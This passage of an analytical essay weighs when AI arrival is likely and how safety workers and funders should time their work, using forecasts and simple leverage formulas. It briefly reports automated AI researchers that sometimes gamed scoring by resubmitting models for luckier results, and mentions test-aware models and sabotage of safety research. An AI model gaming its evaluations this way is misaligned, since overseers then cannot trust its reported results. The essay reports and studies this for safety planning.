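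The 2035 value is 1.29 times the 2027 value on Mia's numbers and 1.54 times on Will's. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could cut it there by more than 1.29 points on Mia's numbers, or 1.54 on Will's.

That is not a very demanding condition. If the only other difference is the one in the invented example above, with twice the risk in the early world, a worker already meets it. In terms of k, Forethought's correction divides a leverage of 10 by 1.29 or 1.54, which leaves 7.8 or 6.5. It changes the answer only for people who could do slightly more good in the early world than in the late one. Compared with 2045 the correction goes the other way. Mia's 2027 future is worth 1.5 times her 2045 one, and Will's two are about equal, so k either rises or stays where it was. (Mia's four figures for 2045 actually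 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note, which would make the 1.5 about 1.3.)

Mia and Will don't much trust their numbers. They had expected the longest timelines to have the best futures, because the short ones looked so chaotic, and changed their minds partly because they had underrated how much more likely China is to win a slow race. Mia described several of her figures as "illegible guesses", and Will was especially unsure of his in the fourth row. They wrote that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily rank 2027 highest. They mainly wanted readers to remember that V belongs in the calculation. I think they are right about that, and right not to rely on the 1.29. Their own estimates of V differ by a factor of almost five, mostly because Will sets a much higher bar for good enough values.

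One forum reader who liked the note thought that the community pays too little attention to medium and long timelines, perhaps for social reasons. Greenblatt's arguments point the other way, and Multiplier adds that research aimed at a late date is less valuable because more people will be working by then and the researcher has to guess what the systems will look like. A degree at least remains useful if AI has not arrived by the early date. Forethought partly agrees, since direct work on short timelines also builds a group of researchers who can move on to other problems.

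### Different dates for different people

Forethought advises different people to focus on different AI arrival dates. Its advice that direct workers focus on early dates depends on their being able to start at once. If AI arrives by the end of 2027, there is no time to train newcomers, so the shortage is of people who already know the subject. In January 2026, Mia and Will wrote in Forethought's note that such researchers and policymakers could plausibly achieve the extra 30% to 50% of risk reduction that an early focus requires. By October, the end of 2027 was less than fifteen months away, so the advice now covers fewer people and projects, and no longer applies to someone who would need a year to learn the field.

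Money is different, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on safety in a year or two. If AI comes early, the safety community may well be rich from its investments in AI companies but unable to use most of the money. By 2035 funders could have started organisations and trained people to run them. They could also hire AI workers, which Forethought thinks may be far easier to scale than hiring people, since an AI that can do a job once can do it thousands of times to the same standard. Forethought therefore advises funders to focus on scenarios where AI arrives closer to 2035.

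People who want to improve the future beyond preventing a takeover are trying to raise V. Their gain is A₁ × (V₁ − V₀), so their work is wasted in every world where AI takes over. Forethought thinks a takeover is less likely if AI comes later, and tentatively recommends that these people focus on scenarios where AI arrives in 2045. Forethought couldn't tell whether V would be easier to raise by then. A few more decades of study might reveal better ways to prevent coups or keep public debate honest, but the people who discover them might have less influence on AI development.

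Will's low estimates of V make this kind of work look very attractive. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of avoiding a takeover is 80%. Raising that chance by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 0.044, or 0.00044. Raising V by one point is worth 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008, which is 18 times as much. With Mia's figure for V, the ratio is about four. Nobody knows which point is easier to gain, so this doesn't settle what to work on. But anyone who shares Will's view of the future has less reason to hurry than someone who thinks avoiding a takeover is nearly the whole problem.

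Some work is clearly more valuable if AI arrives at a particular time. Forethought thinks outreach to high school students, or support for candidates in state elections who might hold national office ten years later, would be far more valuable if AI comes in 2035 or 2045. Writing detailed plans that use only the safety techniques available today would be most valuable if it comes in 2027.

### If AI does most of the safety work

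On the rival view, present work probably doesn't matter much, because people will do most of the decisive safety research in crunch time, when AI systems can do a large part of the labour. The most useful thing to learn now is therefore how to get trustworthy work out of those systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar plans. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that all three expect to rely more and more on AI to make later AI safe.

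A short forum post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, distinguishes two assumptions people make about how human and AI work combine. In the additive model, alignment takes a certain amount of research, humans do some and AI does more, and only the total matters. In the multiplicative model, humans become supervisors, and progress is limited by how well they can direct the AI and judge its work. Better human understanding then makes every hour of AI labour more productive.

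An example shows how much these differ. Suppose, as before, that people do 10 units of work before an early arrival and 100 before a late one, so k is 10. The problem might need anything from 1 to 10,000 units, and each doubling of work is equally likely to solve it. Now suppose AI also contributes, either by adding 90 units in both worlds or by multiplying each human unit by ten.

| Model | Early total | Total after one more human unit | Added chance of success | k |
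|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI labour | 10 | 11 | 1.0 points | 10 |
| Additive, AI adds 90 | 100 | 101 | 0.11 points | 1.9 |
| Multiplicative, AI multiplies by 10 | 100 | 110 | 1.0 points | 10 |

In the additive case, AI labour reduces the value of an extra unit of human work to about a tenth of what it was, and k falls to 1.9 because the totals are now 100 and 190. If AI adds 1,000 units instead, k is about 1.1, and there is hardly any reason to prefer an early world. In the multiplicative case, the early total is also 100, but the extra human unit is worth as much as it was without AI, because the factor of ten applies in both worlds and cancels out.

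The additive result depends on AI doing the same amount of work in both worlds, but Forethought expects a longer period of useful AI labour if AI comes late. If AI adds 90 units in the early world and 900 in the late one, the totals are 100 and 1,000, and k is back at 10. An hour of human work in the early world is still worth only a tenth of what it would be without AI labour. So someone can believe both that early worlds have far more leverage than late ones and that nothing they do this year matters very much.

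Cotra's main worry about the companies' plan is that they won't carry it out. Under pressure from competitors, a company with the equivalent of 100,000 excellent researchers might put only 100 on safety. She said that could still be more than its human safety staff, but it would be little compared with the pace of everything else. AI labour on that scale would not dwarf today's field, which has hundreds of people. Deep theory also has what Ord called serial depth, so Cotra pointed out that a hundred AIs working in parallel will all be waiting for whichever one finds the next step. The early systems might also be good at AI research and poor at everything else.

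When Cotra spoke, more than 80% of Coefficient Giving's grant money went on salaries, and she thought that in a few years most of it should perhaps buy AI labour. That would strengthen the case for funders to wait. But she warned that when AI labour is most useful, the leading company may keep its best system private or charge a great deal for it, because it wants the same chips for its own research. She suggested that a funder could hedge by owning chips or shares in chipmakers.

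Readers of the additive and multiplicative post disagreed about where the bottleneck will be. One thought that human supervisors would be a bottleneck only briefly, and that the main limit would be people's fear of using the strongest systems. In that reader's view, the best preparation is work on oversight (ways to monitor and check AI systems), which helps everybody's research at once. The post's author answered that this assumes someone can estimate how likely a given use of AI is to cause a catastrophe, and that only more basic research could make such estimates meaningful. The reader replied that a safety team can at least tell when it is equally worried about two plans.

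Another reader asked whether present research is then mainly a way to train researchers. The author hadn't meant that, but thought that training people and producing findings both mattered. The distinction matters when choosing a project, because a finding that an AI could reproduce in an afternoon in 2029 belongs in the additive model whatever its quality today, while the judgement someone gained by producing it may still multiply. The post *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues for a third use of present work. Even a line of research that is far from finished, it argues, can serve as a prompt for later AI researchers, who would otherwise have to choose their own directions. If that is right, a project can be worth starting now even if nobody could finish it in time.

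### What automated researchers could do by August 2026

Experiments at Anthropic give some idea of how far AI's work might outweigh people's. In April 2026 Anthropic reported on a task in which a weak model has to train a stronger one without holding it back to its own level. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers got to 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working mostly on their own, reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined research, at a cost of about $18,000. According to The Decoder, the gains then disappeared in production.

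*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the later, broader experiment, in which copies of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known faults of AI models, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five copies worked side by side for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way of retraining a small model, wrote it up, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score from three to five public tests. The score was a geometric mean, so a single test without improvement reduced a method's score to zero. The researchers kept a further test hidden and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

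On all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test, and the methods the researchers picked for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year in technical safety research and a published paper on one of the faults each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The AI researchers overtook the best human idea on every fault that people had tried, after an average of 6.4 hours. They cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

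The design of the comparison favours the AI, as Chen and colleagues say. People could not improve their ideas after submitting them, while the AI's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and more at stake, might also have done better. The price gap is harder to dismiss, since a million dollars buys about 6,700 hours of human work or 250,000 hours of AI work, though this leaves out the cost of chips for training.

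The most interesting test for choosing between the two models gave 30 new AI runs a human idea to start from. They did no better than 30 runs that chose their own direction. This looks like evidence for the additive model, since human guidance did not multiply the AI's output, but all the runs had read the same survey of published research, nearly all of it presumably human work. One run on flattery closed 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score with the survey and 20.7% when the team took it away. This is only one run, but it suggests that years of earlier human research still raised the AI's output, although one person's eight hours on top of that did not.

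Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the companies' plan. Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the retrained model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

None of this shows that AI can do alignment research in general. The study covered ten faults that people had already found, named and built tests for. A fault that nobody has noticed has no test for the AI researchers to improve against. The team did not check whether the fixes survive long further training on other tasks, and it measured general ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so damage elsewhere would not have shown up. Dangerous behaviour that appears only after an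 AI has worked for days would also be much slower to study than a fault that shows up after half an hour of training. The AI researchers also sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, most of which resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that these systems were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Research that nobody can easily check

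Human effort now may still have high leverage in the parts of safety research that those tests left out. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) set aside the danger that AIs doing the research might sabotage it, and asked what could go wrong if the AIs were honest. They argue that someone eventually has to judge whether all the evidence together shows that the next system is safe, a task that has no clear criteria and at which human judgement is unreliable.

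Results that share a flaw are hard to add up. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that each of five tests misses a dangerous system 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they share one mistaken assumption, all five could miss it 20% of the time. Copies of a single AI model have the same training and will tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand experiments by them may be worth much less than a thousand experiments by different people. Training on human approval makes this worse, because it leaves the errors that human reviewers are least likely to spot. Some would be errors that no reviewer thinks to look for, as when an AI names a file "scheming_test" and so reveals to the model being examined that this is a test.

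In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because the experiment that exposes the error could be the release of a dangerous system. They report little progress on training AI to do this kind of judging reliably.

If they are right, safety research is partly additive and partly multiplicative, and k differs between projects. AI is likely to do far more tuning of models against public benchmarks than people can, so an extra hour on it now counts for little more in an early world than in a late one. An hour that makes people better at judging evidence about AI systems keeps its leverage, provided that those people are in a position to judge when the time comes and that they judge well. One reader of the additive and multiplicative post, who found AI useful only on questions he could almost answer himself, called AI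 a multiplier of competence "where some competence values are negative".

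## How the conclusion changes with the odds of early arrival

How much more an hour is worth now than later depends on p, the probability of an early world. Forecasters published very different probabilities in 2026, partly because they were forecasting different events.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), its forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that AI would probably be able to take over AI research in 2027. Later that month, the business magazine Inc. Russia reported that Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had become more confident of AGI by 2028.

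The longer forecasts in the table are Ord's own, published in March, and one he cites by Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. Ord also notes that, within five years, the average Metaculus forecast of the time left until AGI shrank from about 50 years to about 5.

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI | Probably in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |
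| AI Futures Project | November | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | November | AGI | 65% by 2028, up from 50% |
| Ord | March | AI that could take over the world and is doubling the pace of science | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil | March, as cited by Ord | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

The important date for choosing a plan is the one after which the work no longer helps, which is why Ord picked his event. The first event in the table comes earlier, and if Cotra is right, some of the most useful safety work will happen after it. The AI Futures forecasters expect the gap to be short, because AI researchers would immediately start improving AI. Still, anyone who treats the first event as the deadline will overestimate p.

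The condition about a slowdown also matters. Suppose someone gives early arrival a 50% chance if nobody slows down, and thinks there is a 20% chance that companies or governments will delay it past the date in question. Their p is then 40%.

### What moved the shortest forecasts

The AI Futures forecasters changed their minds mainly because of one report. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In their report, published on 5 November, they estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

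Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI's contribution had sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given such a large effect less than a 4% chance by November. Simple extrapolations put AI's takeover of AI research between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they reran their full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027, three months away.

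These projections are less independent than they look, since several start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's own reports. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions, and they could not say with confidence why their earlier model had been wrong. People outside Anthropic also can't check the most important input. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors.

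The same article describes how far opinion has moved. Paul Christiano, whose old forecast Hanson called crazy, now sits on OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself, he sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls such a short timeline an outlier even among people who fear these disasters. It also reports that an OpenAI study, using a measure similar to METR's main one, found only a small increase in the company's rate of progress.

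Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader criticism of forecasts based on METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Naam compares these forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. At an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could handle grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam adds that Anthropic hasn't published data of the same quality. Anthropic may be moving faster than OpenAI, but outsiders can't tell.

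The record of past forecasts doesn't settle the matter. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. Experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders had been a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18.

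On the other hand, *AI 2027* was too fast at first. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on its numerical predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to about 75%. In November, Lifland and colleagues said the world was five months ahead of the scenario, but they were comparing only how much AI speeds up AI research, so the two statements could both be true.

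The forecasts also depend on judgements that nobody can test yet. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that a new model had impressed him, and he now thought AI would need a time horizon of one year for this, instead of the three he had previously estimated. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) conceded that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough. Kwa, in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, points out that one number in the forecasting model, which sets how quickly the growth of time horizons accelerates, can move the date from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on it.

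### Why Ord wants a wide spread

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argues that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates rather than have a short or long timeline. One reason is that well-informed people disagree by decades, so someone with a narrow forecast has to believe that nearly everyone who disagrees is mistaken, even though they come from different fields and know different things. The other is that individual experts also have wide ranges, including those famous for predicting an early date.

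His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project. In March, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His probability curve rises steeply to a peak in 2028 and then falls slowly over decades. His median was 2030, and his 80% range, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10%, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

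Ord imagines a policymaker hearing all this and concluding that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. He thinks that would be a better summary than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five. Ord's own forecast is even wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. In July he still gave 2038, though he said he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

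A wide spread of possible arrival dates raises the odds of early arrival for people with late medians and lowers them for people with early medians. Someone who is nearly sure of 2038 might give a 2% chance of arrival within five years, while Ord, with the same median, gives about 20%. If k is 10, that difference raises the value of an hour now from 1.2 later hours to 3.5. Someone who is nearly sure of 2030 might give a 95% chance of arrival before 2033, whereas Kokotajlo's figures in March came to 63%. Ord's advice would therefore make sceptics hurry more and people who expect AI soon hurry less.

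Ord's argument from disagreement is weaker if some of the people who disagree are less reliable, and Todd's scores are a reason to give superforecasters less weight than they usually get. But Todd scored predictions of how fast AI would progress, and someone can be right about that and wrong about how far AI still has to go. Ord notes that AI keeps going from poor results on a test to nearly perfect ones, and nobody knows how many more tests there will be before it can do everything.

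He suggests that averaging the forecasts of several experts is a reasonable approach. For a plan that pays off only after 2027, the middle of the AI Futures range gives a p of 50%. Ord's range begins in 2029, so 5% is a fair guess at his figure. Someone who trusts both equally would use 27.5%. If k is 3, an hour now is worth about 2.1 later hours to that person, compared with 4 for someone who trusts only AI Futures and 1.2 for someone who trusts only Ord. These estimates are rough, since the two forecasts are for slightly different events and Ord's range predates METR's report.

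### A fast plan against a slow one

Ord applied this reasoning to his own decision about whether to write another book. After *The Precipice* came out, he thought AI was too close for that. A book takes about five years to have much effect, counting planning, finding a publisher, writing, waiting for publication and a year or more for readers to act on it. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five. The risk of being too late therefore lowers the book's expected value by about a fifth, much less than he had assumed.

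The 80% doesn't take into account what else he could do with the time. Suppose a fast plan achieves 1 unit if AI comes late and k units if it comes early, while a slow plan achieves R units if AI comes late and nothing if it comes early. The slow plan is better when

(1 − p) × R > (1 − p) + p × k

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) gives

R > 1 + k × p/(1 − p)

This is the same expression that gave the value of an hour now, measured in later hours. The table shows how many times better the slow plan has to be than the fast plan in late worlds, for some illustrative values.

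| Chance that AI arrives before the slow plan pays | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| 80% | 5 | 13 | 41 |

Ord's book corresponds to k = 1 and p = 20%, since a plan that keeps 80% of its value has to start out 1.25 times as good as the best fast alternative. He acknowledges that fewer people work on AI safety now than will later, and that this can count for more than the risk of finishing too late. With k = 3, the book would need to be 1.75 times as good. Ord says it is not uncommon for someone's best option to be several times better than the next, which would easily meet that requirement. He guesses that a best option that takes five to ten years to pay off remains the best about half the time after allowing for early arrival.

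At 80% odds of early arrival, the slow plan has to be 5 times as good if k is 1 and 13 times as good if k is 3. Few people have a slow plan that good, and those who think they do should check whether they are overrating it because they like it.

The same formula gives the highest p at which a slow plan is still worth choosing:

p = (R − 1)/(R − 1 + k)

With k = 3, a slow plan that is 1.5 times as good as the fast one stops being the better choice once p, the probability of early arrival, passes 14%. That threshold is 40% if the slow plan is three times as good, and 75% if it is ten times as good. An error of ten percentage points in p doesn't change which plan most people should choose, because their slow plan is either far better than it needs to be or far from good enough.

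Ord has since said that a five-year project that loses half its value to early arrival would still easily be worth choosing if it had ten times the impact of the alternative. At p = 50%, this is true if k is 1 or 3, because the project then needs to be only 2 or 4 times as good as the alternative. If k is 10, it needs to be 11 times as good, so it falls just short.

His examples of slow projects are impressive, but they are all projects that succeeded. He and Will MacAskill started Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 have joined. When he first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now employs hundreds of people. Most new organisations stay small and most books have few readers, so R should be an average that includes the failures. The fast plan should also be judged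 by an average that includes failures, though each failure there takes less time.

A person's p also depends on the plan, because p is the chance that AI arrives before that plan pays off. Ord breaks down Kokotajlo's March forecast by American presidential term, with a 28% chance that AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later.

| Plan pays off by | Kokotajlo's p in March 2026 | Slow plan must be better by, k = 1 | Slow plan must be better by, k = 3 |
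|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 28% | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| January 2033 | 63% | 2.7 times | 6.1 times |
| January 2037 | 76% | 4.2 times | 10.5 times |

Even on a forecast many people would find alarming, a two- or three-year project can be worth choosing if it is a little over twice as good as the fast alternative. A ten-year project has to be about ten times as good.

The November forecasts complicate this. If the chance of arrival before 2028 is 65% and k is 3, a plan that produces results in 2028 has to be 6.6 times as good as the fast one. But a fast plan started in December 2026 also has to take effect before AI arrives. If it delivers only a quarter of its early value in time, the slow plan needs to be just 2.4 times as good. As the expected date gets closer, p rises but people can do less before AI arrives. Someone who believes the shortest forecasts may therefore have a weaker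 reason to drop a long project than someone who expects AI in three years.

### Hedging and betting

Ord distinguishes hedging against early arrival from betting on it. Hedging means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it, while still preparing for later arrival. Betting means planning as if early arrival were certain.

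He illustrates this with a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the first group is right. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, which wouldn't be ready in time to help within a year but could save the town if the eruption came later. A mayor who only plans the evacuation is betting on the early date, but that is still better than doing neither because some experts said ten years.

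Ord thinks governments and universities do far too little to prepare for early arrival, but he worries that safety workers may have gone from hedging against it to betting on it. His evidence is that he sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. He isn't sure, because it is hard to find out what all the safety workers are working on.

To illustrate the loss from a poor split, suppose that 100 people are divided between preparing for an early arrival and preparing for a late one, and that neither group's work helps in the other case. Suppose also that each doubling of a group adds the same amount to its chance of success, as in Cotton-Barratt's rule, and that success is equally valuable in both cases. The best split then matches the probabilities, so if p is 20%, 20 people should prepare for the early arrival. For each split, the table shows how many people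 would achieve as much as these 100 if they were divided ideally.

| People preparing for early / late arrival | p = 20% | p = 50% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 80 | 100 | 80 | 44 |
| 33 / 67 | 96 | 94 | 63 |
| 50 / 50 | 82 | 100 | 82 |
| 90 / 10 | 26 | 60 | 96 |

With an even split, the community never loses more than the equivalent of 18 people, whichever of the three probabilities is right. With 90 people on early arrival, it loses the equivalent of 4 if p is 80% and 74 if p is 20%. A community that doesn't know p should therefore stay well away from lopsided splits. If success in the early case were worth twice as much, for example because the danger was greater, the best number of people to put on early arrival at p = 20% would rise from 20 to 33, and this shift is a hedge in Ord's sense.

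Someone joining this community should consider both the odds and where others are working. If 90 people are preparing for early arrival, 10 for late arrival and p is 50%, the newcomer adds nine times as much by joining the smaller group. The advantage disappears if about 90 more people will join that group before a late arrival, because the newcomer is then one of a hundred. The prospect of others joining later is the strongest reason to keep favouring early work, and it depends on the field continuing to grow.

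In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), his response to the November forecasts, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI takes over AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some people have started to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He writes that a plan that assumes more time than that is not a good plan, and that a plan that assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 needs a fallback in case they don't. He hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

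This standard is too strict for a single project, because it would rule out nearly everything that takes more than a year. It makes more sense for a whole community. Ord wants the community to have somebody preparing for AI to arrive at each plausible date, but doesn't think each person needs to cover them all. He says people who can achieve something now should carry on, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might come first. The founder might later feel foolish, but that wouldn't mean the decision was wrong.

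Ord insists that none of this is a reason to ease off. He says we are in a race against AI without knowing whether it is a sprint or a marathon, and that time matters in both. This is consistent with the formula for any work that keeps its value, since the ratio is then never less than 1, whatever p is. Slow projects also lose some expected value when they are delayed. If Ord's one-in-five chance is spread evenly over five years and continues at that rate, a book started a year late has a 76% chance of being in time instead of 80%, a loss of about 5% of its expected value. A loss of that size is a good reason to start the book this year, but not to work on it through the night.

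He also warns that ministers shouldn't use uncertainty as a reason to choose whichever credible date is most convenient. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, because it probably won't until the events have begun, when only crude responses will be left.

### When the date passes

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 forum post, proposed that people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025. It did not recommend relaxing before then. Its author suspected that the whole approach was partly misguided, and expected people in 2028 to say only that timelines were "maybe a little longer than we once thought".

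Many replies disputed the choice of 2028. One reader said that most of the people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so a 2028 without transformative AI would not contradict them. Another suggested 2032 or 2034, because AI progress depends heavily on companies buying more computing power each year, and he expected that growth to slow a lot by about 2030 if transformative AI hadn't arrived. The post's author answered that nearly everything he heard was about the next few years. He also asked what observation in 2028 would count against the worry, and one reader said very little would.

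A reader who agreed about burnout thought that if AI is probably some years off, most people should rest more now and sprint when it is close, while a few sprint now in case it comes sooner. This reader thought the worst schedule would be to work flat out until 2028 and then ease off, and predicted that in 2028 both sides would think they had been proved right.

In the replies, one reader also pointed out that a quiet 2028 would be evidence about when AI will arrive but very little evidence about how dangerous it will be. But the post was partly about whether people were so frightened because of the evidence or because of their own distress. What happens by a given date is a poor test of that, and the author accepted that he hadn't engaged with the forecasts people had actually made. In any case, after the autumn of 2026 it seems unlikely that 2028 will feel like 2025.

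We can calculate how p should change after a quiet period. Kokotajlo's March forecast puts the chance of transformative AI at 28% before January 2029 and 35% during the presidential term that follows. If it hasn't arrived by January 2029, the chance that it arrives during that term rises to 35/72, or 49%. Someone in that position would have no reason to relax, because the next four years would be more dangerous than the nearly three years just past.

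However, a quiet period is also evidence about whom to believe. Take again someone who gives equal trust to the AI Futures figure of 50% before 2028 and the guess of 5% for Ord. If 2027 passes without incident, that outcome had a 50% chance under the AI Futures figure and a 95% chance under the guess for Ord. Trust in AI Futures should then fall only from 50% to about 34%, since a 50% forecast is hardly refuted when the event doesn't happen.

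The public is unlikely to do this calculation. Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole field when 2027 passes, because so many news outlets reported the scenario as a precise prediction when its writers had meant it as an important illustration. Cotton-Barratt feared this embarrassment in 2015. Lifland and colleagues have made it more likely by putting 2027 in the title of a forecast, since most readers will remember the year but not the range and condition given with it.

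Someone with an urgent plan has to decide in advance how far a forecast must move before the plan changes. They can use the limit on p from the previous section as the threshold. A person with k = 3 and a slow plan three times as good as the fast one should switch when p passes 40%. If new evidence raises p from 20% to 35%, they should keep their plan, however alarming the news feels. If it raises p from 35% to 45%, they should think seriously about switching. They can write the threshold down while they are calm and check it against each new forecast.

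A person partway through a project should consider the chance that advanced AI arrives in the time left to finish it, which is usually lower than the chance of arrival over the whole project. Someone three years into a five-year project has two years to go, while a new plan would start from nothing. The project may also achieve something before it is finished, so continuing can be worthwhile even at higher odds of early arrival. A campaigner for a pause in AI development has described people who dropped projects that would peak in 2029, then spent months looking for faster ones that turned out to be worse. They had assumed that work counts only if they finish it before the median forecast date for AI's arrival.

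Forecasts can also reverse faster than people can change course. In 2025, after the scenario came out, one of its writers said that his timelines had lengthened by about a year. His colleagues moved their dates earlier in April 2026, slightly earlier in August and much earlier in November. Somebody who changed plans each time would have lost time with each switch and finished very little. When forecasts are this unsteady, it is worth giving up some expected value for a plan that is easy to reverse, such as a leave of absence instead of a resignation, or a six-month trial of the fast project before leaving the slow one.

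## When fast, rough work beats slow, careful work

If an hour of safety work now is worth several later hours, people should do more of the work now, but not necessarily less carefully. The early hour is worth more because its effects matter more, including any harm. Someone who thinks a sound finding is worth eleven times as much this year as in 2035 should expect a false one to do about eleven times as much harm, because it misleads people when their work matters most. Since benefit and harm grow by about the same factor, the higher value of early work doesn't change whether a rough study is better than a careful one.

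Starting a ten-week study early doesn't lower its quality. Skipping its checks might save another six weeks, so the case for rushing depends on how much those six weeks matter. They can matter a lot if the researcher's next step depends on the answer, or if somebody has to make a decision before a careful study could end.

### Quick tests and early answers

Alignment researchers who give advice on speed mostly recommend getting answers sooner, but they are wary of cutting corners. In *My Research Process* (2025), Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, says a project usually starts in confusion, and each experiment suggests the next. These experiments can't run in parallel, so the time each one takes largely determines the length of the project. Nanda therefore tests code on a small model, trains on a little data to check for any effect, and puts off long,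 conclusive experiments until he knows which are worth running. He also looks for the fastest way to find out whether a direction is doomed, since spending weeks or months on a failed direction is among the biggest wastes of time.

Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, recommends testing an idea the quickest way first. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), he suggests starting with 10 to 100 messages to a chatbot, then adding worked examples to the prompt, then generating many answers and keeping the best. He suggests retraining the model only after that, with reinforcement learning as a last resort. He also recommends cutting any experiment that researchers run often to about 16 hours or less, so they can start it in the evening and plan the next one in the morning. One way to do this is to test on 300 or 1,000 examples instead of a full set.

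Even an unreliable test can save a lot of time. In an invented example, 60% of ideas are doomed and a full project takes 20 weeks. A researcher who carries out every idea in full needs 50 weeks per success. If she first runs a one-week test that gives the right verdict 70% of the time, 46% of her ideas pass, and a success takes her 36 weeks on average. The test also throws out 30% of the good ideas, which hardly matters if she has plenty more but matters a great deal if good ideas are rare.

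Perez said in an interview that pursuing a wrong direction often wastes little time, because he finds out within a day, and sometimes within a few messages to a model. He also said that his style suits quick, informative experiments and is less relevant to conceptual work. One commenter replied that choosing whatever is quick and easy produces mediocre projects that someone else would have done anyway. Perez thought the disagreement was partly about whether alignment is short of ideas or short of people to carry them out.

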